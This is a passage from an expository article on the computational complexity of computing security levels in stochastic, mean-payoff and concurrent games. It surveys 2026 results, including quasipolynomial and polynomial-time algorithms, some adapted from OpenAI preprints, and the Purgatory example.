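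The problem is therefore in NP and also in coNP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proof that the answer is "no" in polynomial time. This is good evidence that the problem isn't NP-hard, because if it were, NP and coNP would be the same class, which most computer scientists doubt.

After 1992, the search for a polynomial-time algorithm centred on Condon's simple stochastic games. Andersson and Miltersen showed in 2009 that a polynomial-time algorithm for these games would give one for all turn-based stochastic games with discounted or long-run average payoffs, and vice versa.

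### Exact levels when players move simultaneously

In a turn-based game with rational data, the security levels are rational, and their numerators and denominators have a manageable number of digits. When players move simultaneously, the levels can be irrational, as in the game with level (√41 − 5)/2. A computer can store such a level as the root of an equation, but comparing it with an offer can be hard.

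Suppose that the first state leads to one of n other states with equal probability, and that the level in each of those contains a different square root. The level in the first state then contains the sum of these roots. Asking whether it is at least some fraction amounts to asking whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given number. Sums of square roots can be extremely close together. For instance,

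√5 + √6 + √18 ≈ 8.928198 and √4 + √12 + √12 ≈ 8.928203.

For longer sums, nobody knows whether polynomially many digits are always enough to tell which is larger. It has been an open question for decades whether this comparison problem is even in NP.

Asadi and Chatterjee (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, proved a stronger hardness result for long-run averages. Deciding whether the level reaches a given threshold is at least as hard as PosSLP, the problem of deciding whether a short program of additions, subtractions and multiplications produces a positive number. A computer can't simply write out the result and check its sign, because the numbers can be enormous. For example, starting from 2 and squaring 40 times gives a number with more than 300 billion digits.

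They also improved the upper bound. The best known bound had been PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. They showed that both a "yes" and a "no" answer can be expressed as the claim that some system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

An approximation is enough for most agreements, because a player who has estimated the floor to within 0.001 can judge any offer more than 0.001 away from that estimate. Batziou and colleagues placed the approximation problem for Shapley's games in the class UEOPL ("unique end of potential line"). A problem in this class asks for the only end of a line of configurations, which can be exponentially long. A short program computes each configuration's neighbours and its potential, a number that rises along the line.

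UEOPL lies inside PPAD, so approximating security levels is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game, and is easier unless the two classes are equally hard. The proof that the problem is in UEOPL uses the facts that T is a contraction and that raising the guesses never lowers the updated values. Batziou and colleagues also gave an algorithm for maps with these properties that works well when there are very few states. With three states, the number of times it applies T grows only in proportion to the number of digits of accuracy wanted.

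### Quasipolynomial time: October 2026

Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, use only the contraction property. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, every level on the averaged scale does too. For each state, their algorithm keeps an interval that is certain to contain the level. The intervals all have the same length, and each round cuts an eighth off one end of every interval. Reducing the length from 1 to one millionth takes 104 rounds, whatever δ is.

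It is hard to know which end to cut. With one state, the algorithm can apply T to the midpoint and check whether the result is higher or lower. With several states, this test can give the wrong answer. Suppose state 1 pays nothing and leads to state 2, which pays nothing forever, so both levels are 0. If δ = 0.9 and the guesses are 0.5 for state 1 and 1 for state 2, then T raises the guess for state 1 to 0.9, further from its true level, because the guess for state 2 is far too high.

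T is guaranteed to move the guess in the right direction only for the state with the largest error. If that error is E, the updated guess for that state is within δE of the true level, so it is closer than before. But the algorithm doesn't know which state has the largest error.

The algorithm therefore computes a label for each state. The label must be "low" if the level lies in the lowest eighth of its interval and "high" if it lies in the highest eighth. The algorithm cuts the top of the interval when the label is "low" and the bottom when it is "high". If the level lies between those eighths, either cut is safe, even if the label is wrong.

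The labels come from two steps:

1. **Thin labels.** The algorithm splits the states into those with narrower and those with wider intervals, which can differ in length inside this step. It solves the problem for each half while holding the other half at the midpoints, then combines the answers. The labels this gives are reliable only for levels extremely close to an end, within a distance proportional to 1 − δ.
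2. **Boosting.** The algorithm computes many sets of thin labels and takes a majority vote. The method comes from machine learning, where AdaBoost combines many predictors that are barely better than guessing into one accurate predictor by giving more weight to the cases that earlier predictors got wrong.

If no consistent set of labels exists, the midpoints are already close enough to the levels, and the algorithm returns them.

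Each call works on two problems with half as many states, so 1,024 states take ten halvings to reach a single state. For d states and an error of at most ε, the total number of operations is at most

(log(1/((1 − δ)ε)))^(C log² d),

where C is a constant. The quantity 1/(1 − δ) now appears only inside a logarithm, which makes the running time quasipolynomial.

The algorithm computes levels exactly in a simple stochastic game. These levels are fractions whose denominators have at most polynomially many digits, and two different fractions of this kind can't be arbitrarily close, so a good enough approximation leaves only one possible value. Shapley's games can have irrational levels, so the algorithm only approximates levels in those games.

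Chen, Li and Yannakakis had already shown in 2024 that an algorithm needs to apply T only polynomially many times, but choosing where to apply it took exponential time. Feodorov and Haslebacher then used a decomposition theorem from this line of work to get the first deterministic subexponential algorithm for simple stochastic games, according to Chen and Li's *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* (2026). Randomised subexponential algorithms for these games had existed for much longer.

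For ordinary games, the new bound is far worse than the old one. Suppose that C = 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, and ignore ε. With 1,024 states, the bound is the 100th power of the number of binary digits in 1/(1 − δ). This is smaller than 1/(1 − δ) only if 1 − δ is below about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

### OpenAI's preprints on mean-payoff games

*Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in mathematics on the night of 6 October 2026. An unreleased internal OpenAI model produced the manuscripts. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026), an index of the results in theoretical computer science and related fields, lists a group of quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games.

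In a mean-payoff game, two players take turns moving a token along the arrows of a graph. Each arrow has a payoff, and the players care about the long-run average. If both use stationary strategies and no moves are random, the token eventually repeats a cycle, and the result is the average payoff on that cycle. A stochastic mean-payoff game also has chance vertices, where the token's next move is random.

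OpenAI's algorithm for the stochastic version finds every vertex from which player 1 can guarantee an average payoff of at least 0. It can also be used to find the security levels, because subtracting a number t from every payoff changes the question to whether player 1 can guarantee at least t, and a search over t then narrows down the level. If the description of the game has length L, the running time is at most 2^(c(log L)²) for some constant c.

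The algorithms by OpenAI and by Soleymani and Farina appeared at about the same time but rely on different properties. OpenAI's use the structure of the games, in particular that raising the values of future states never lowers the value of the current one. Soleymani and Farina's works for any contraction of this type, including those from games with simultaneous moves, but has a larger bound. When the number of digits wanted is polynomial in d, its exponent grows like (log d)³, compared with (log L)² for OpenAI's.

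### Polynomial time: November 2026

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, meaning one whose number of arithmetic operations is bounded by a polynomial in the number of variables and constraints. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the methods known since Khachiyan's ellipsoid algorithm can need more operations when the input numbers have more digits. A linear program computes the security level of a one-shot game, so the number of operations needed to compute that level now has a polynomial bound that depends only on the size of the payoff table.

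Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*, adapted a construction from OpenAI's proof to find approximate fixed points. Their method works for any map that never increases the largest gap between two lists of guesses, and its running time is polynomial in the number of coordinates and the number of digits of accuracy. For a contraction like T, the proof also bounds the distance to the true fixed point, and the running time is polynomial in d, log(1/ε) and log(1/(1 − δ)).

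Their method tries a series of guesses and records whether the map moves each coordinate up or down. As before, only the coordinate with the largest error is sure to move the right way. The algorithm uses this unreliable information by running an imaginary market of experts, each of which bets its wealth on a hypothesis about where a few of the coordinates lie. It chooses guesses so that the experts' total wealth can't grow, whichever way the map moves the coordinates. If the search failed, some experts with correct hypotheses would own more than the market's total wealth, which is impossible. There are too many experts to list, so the algorithm groups those that behave identically and tracks each group's wealth.

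Lu and colleagues apply this to mean-payoff games and don't discuss Shapley's games. But T is a contraction of the required kind, and a computer can apply it in polynomial time by solving one linear program per state. Their result therefore also gives a polynomial-time approximation of Shapley's levels, even when 1 − δ is exponentially small. It also gives exact solutions to simple stochastic games, using the same rounding as Soleymani and Farina's algorithm. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, likewise lists among the new results a polynomial-time algorithm for the optimal strategy in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information.

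With L = log(1/((1 − δ)ε)), the bounds for d states compare as follows:

| Method | Running time |
|---|---|
| Value iteration | proportional to 1/(1 − δ), up to a logarithm |
| Chen, Li and Yannakakis | about dL applications of T, but exponential time to choose them |
| Feodorov and Haslebacher | L to a power of order √d · log d |
| Soleymani and Farina | L to a power of order log² d |
| Lu and colleagues, adapting OpenAI | polynomial in d and L |

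The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but the number of guesses it tries grows like d⁶⁰, which is already 10⁶⁰ for ten states. The result settles the problem's complexity class and may lead to faster methods, but value iteration and policy iteration are still the practical ways to compute a level.

The main theorem of Lu and colleagues is that turn-based mean-payoff games with a fixed number k of chance vertices can be solved exactly in a strongly polynomial number of operations. The solution gives the levels and an optimal strategy for each player. For a game of size N, the number of operations is N to a power of order 2ᵏ.

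The algorithm removes one chance vertex at a time. It replaces the vertex with an exit worth an unknown amount x, then finds the only x that equals the value the vertex would have if play continued from it. Each removal roughly squares the running time, so the exponent doubles with every chance vertex. With no chance vertices, the theorem gives a polynomial-time algorithm for ordinary mean-payoff games, another problem that had been open for decades.

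In a two-player general-sum game, the players can therefore approximate both floors in polynomial time by solving the two auxiliary games. The same holds for any fixed number of players if the punishers can coordinate. If three or more players must randomise independently, finding the punishment level is NP-hard, because it is already NP-hard in a single step.

### Long-run averages and tiny probabilities

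The polynomial-time result doesn't extend to players who move simultaneously and care only about the long-run average. Discounted levels approach the long-run level as the discount factor δ approaches 1, but δ may have to be doubly exponentially close to 1 for a good approximation. The number of digits in 1 − δ is then exponential in the size of the game, so an algorithm that is polynomial in the number of digits takes exponential time.

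A game called Purgatory shows how this happens. A climber has to pass seven terraces. On each one, an opponent hides a coin showing heads or tails, and the climber guesses which. A correct guess takes the climber up one terrace. A wrong guess of tails sends the climber back to the bottom, and a wrong guess of heads loses the game.

The climber can win with probability as close to 1 as desired, but has to guess heads very rarely. Suppose the climber uses a stationary strategy and wants to win with probability at least 0.9. On the top terrace, the opponent may show tails, so the climber can guess heads with probability at most 0.1. One terrace lower, the opponent may show tails there and heads at the top. The climber then gets through the top only about once in ten visits, and risks everything on the lower terrace before each visit. The chance of guessing heads there can be at most about 0.011.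 On the third terrace from the top, the climber has to get past both terraces above in one go, and so on:

| Terrace | Highest safe probability of guessing heads |
|---|---|
| 7 (top) | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 2 | 4.9 × 10⁻³² |
| 1 (bottom) | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶³ |

The number of zeros roughly doubles with each terrace. With 40 terraces, the probability at the bottom would have more than 500 billion zeros after the decimal point.

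If the opponent always shows heads, such a cautious climber must guess heads seven times in a row, which takes more than 10¹²⁴ attempts on average. A discounted version of the game therefore reaches a level of 0.9 only if 1 − δ is below 10⁻¹²⁵.

In simple stochastic games, a strategy is short enough to serve as evidence for the level, but in Purgatory, writing down the probabilities takes exponential space. Storing them in floating-point form, as a few digits and an exponent, solves this problem. However, the known way of checking such a strategy needed an NP oracle, a hypothetical device that answers any NP question in one step. For general long-run averages, near-optimal strategies can also need unlimited memory, as in the Big Match, so they can't serve as evidence directly.

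Asadi and Chatterjee removed the oracle by proving that approximating the long-run level is in TFNP, the class of problems that always have a solution and whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. If the level is known to be at least ε away from a threshold, deciding whether it is above or below the threshold is in both NP and coNP, as it is for simple stochastic games. The same results hold for discounted games in which δ is doubly exponentially close to 1.

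It is still unknown whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for these games. Until November 2026, the best evidence that they are hard to approximate was that they include simple stochastic games, but this no longer counts as evidence.

### From a level to a threat

A punisher needs a strategy, and knowing the victim's security level doesn't always provide one. Suppose a player at a junction can either return to it for a payoff of 0 or move to a state that gives a payoff of 1 at every step. Both states have a long-run average level of 1, so comparing levels doesn't show which move is better, even though a player who always returns to the junction averages 0.

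Discounting removes the ambiguity. On the averaged scale, the place with payoff 1 is worth 1 and the junction is worth δ, so leaving is worth δ and circling once more is worth only δ². Once the levels are known, a player in a discounted turn-based game can find an optimal strategy in linear time by comparing the moves in each state.

Dorfman and Zwick (2026), in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, proved that the ambiguity in mean-payoff games isn't a minor problem, even when chance plays no part. Up to polynomial factors, these four tasks are equally hard:

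- finding the levels and the optimal strategies from scratch
- finding the strategies when all levels are known
- finding the strategies when every level is known to be 0
- finding one player's optimal strategy when the other's is known

Dorfman and Zwick reduce solving any game to the third task, which looks the easiest. They first construct a game in which every vertex is worth μ, the highest level in the original, without having to know μ. They then combine it with its negative, in which every vertex is worth −μ. Every vertex of the combined game is worth the average, 0, so knowing its levels doesn't help solve the original, but its optimal strategies are enough to do so step by step.

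The fourth task matters most for threats. Once the victim's best defence is known, a computer can quickly find the floor by finding the best reply to that defence. But that reply is not always a punishment strategy, because the victim might get more than the floor by switching to another defence.

Players can avoid the difficulty by computing a second number for each vertex, its bias, which measures how much a good start there adds to the total payoff. In the junction example, circling loses the player 1 compared with the average they could get, so it can't satisfy the equation for the bias. With both numbers, optimal strategies are again easy to find.

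When Dorfman and Zwick published their result in October 2026, nobody had a polynomial-time algorithm for any of the four tasks. Lu and colleagues' algorithm now performs all four in polynomial time, because it returns strategies along with the levels. The equivalence still holds, but it no longer shows that recovering a threat is hard.

In discounted games with simultaneous moves, approximate levels are enough if they are accurate to enough digits. The loss is at most 2δε/(1 − δ), so when 1 − δ = 10⁻⁵⁰, levels accurate to 60 decimal places limit it to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The polynomial-time method can compute those digits, and its running time grows only polynomially with their number. Without discounting, the punisher may have to use a strategy with memory, like Mertens and Neyman's, and in games like Purgatory the discount rates used by that strategy can be doubly exponentially small.
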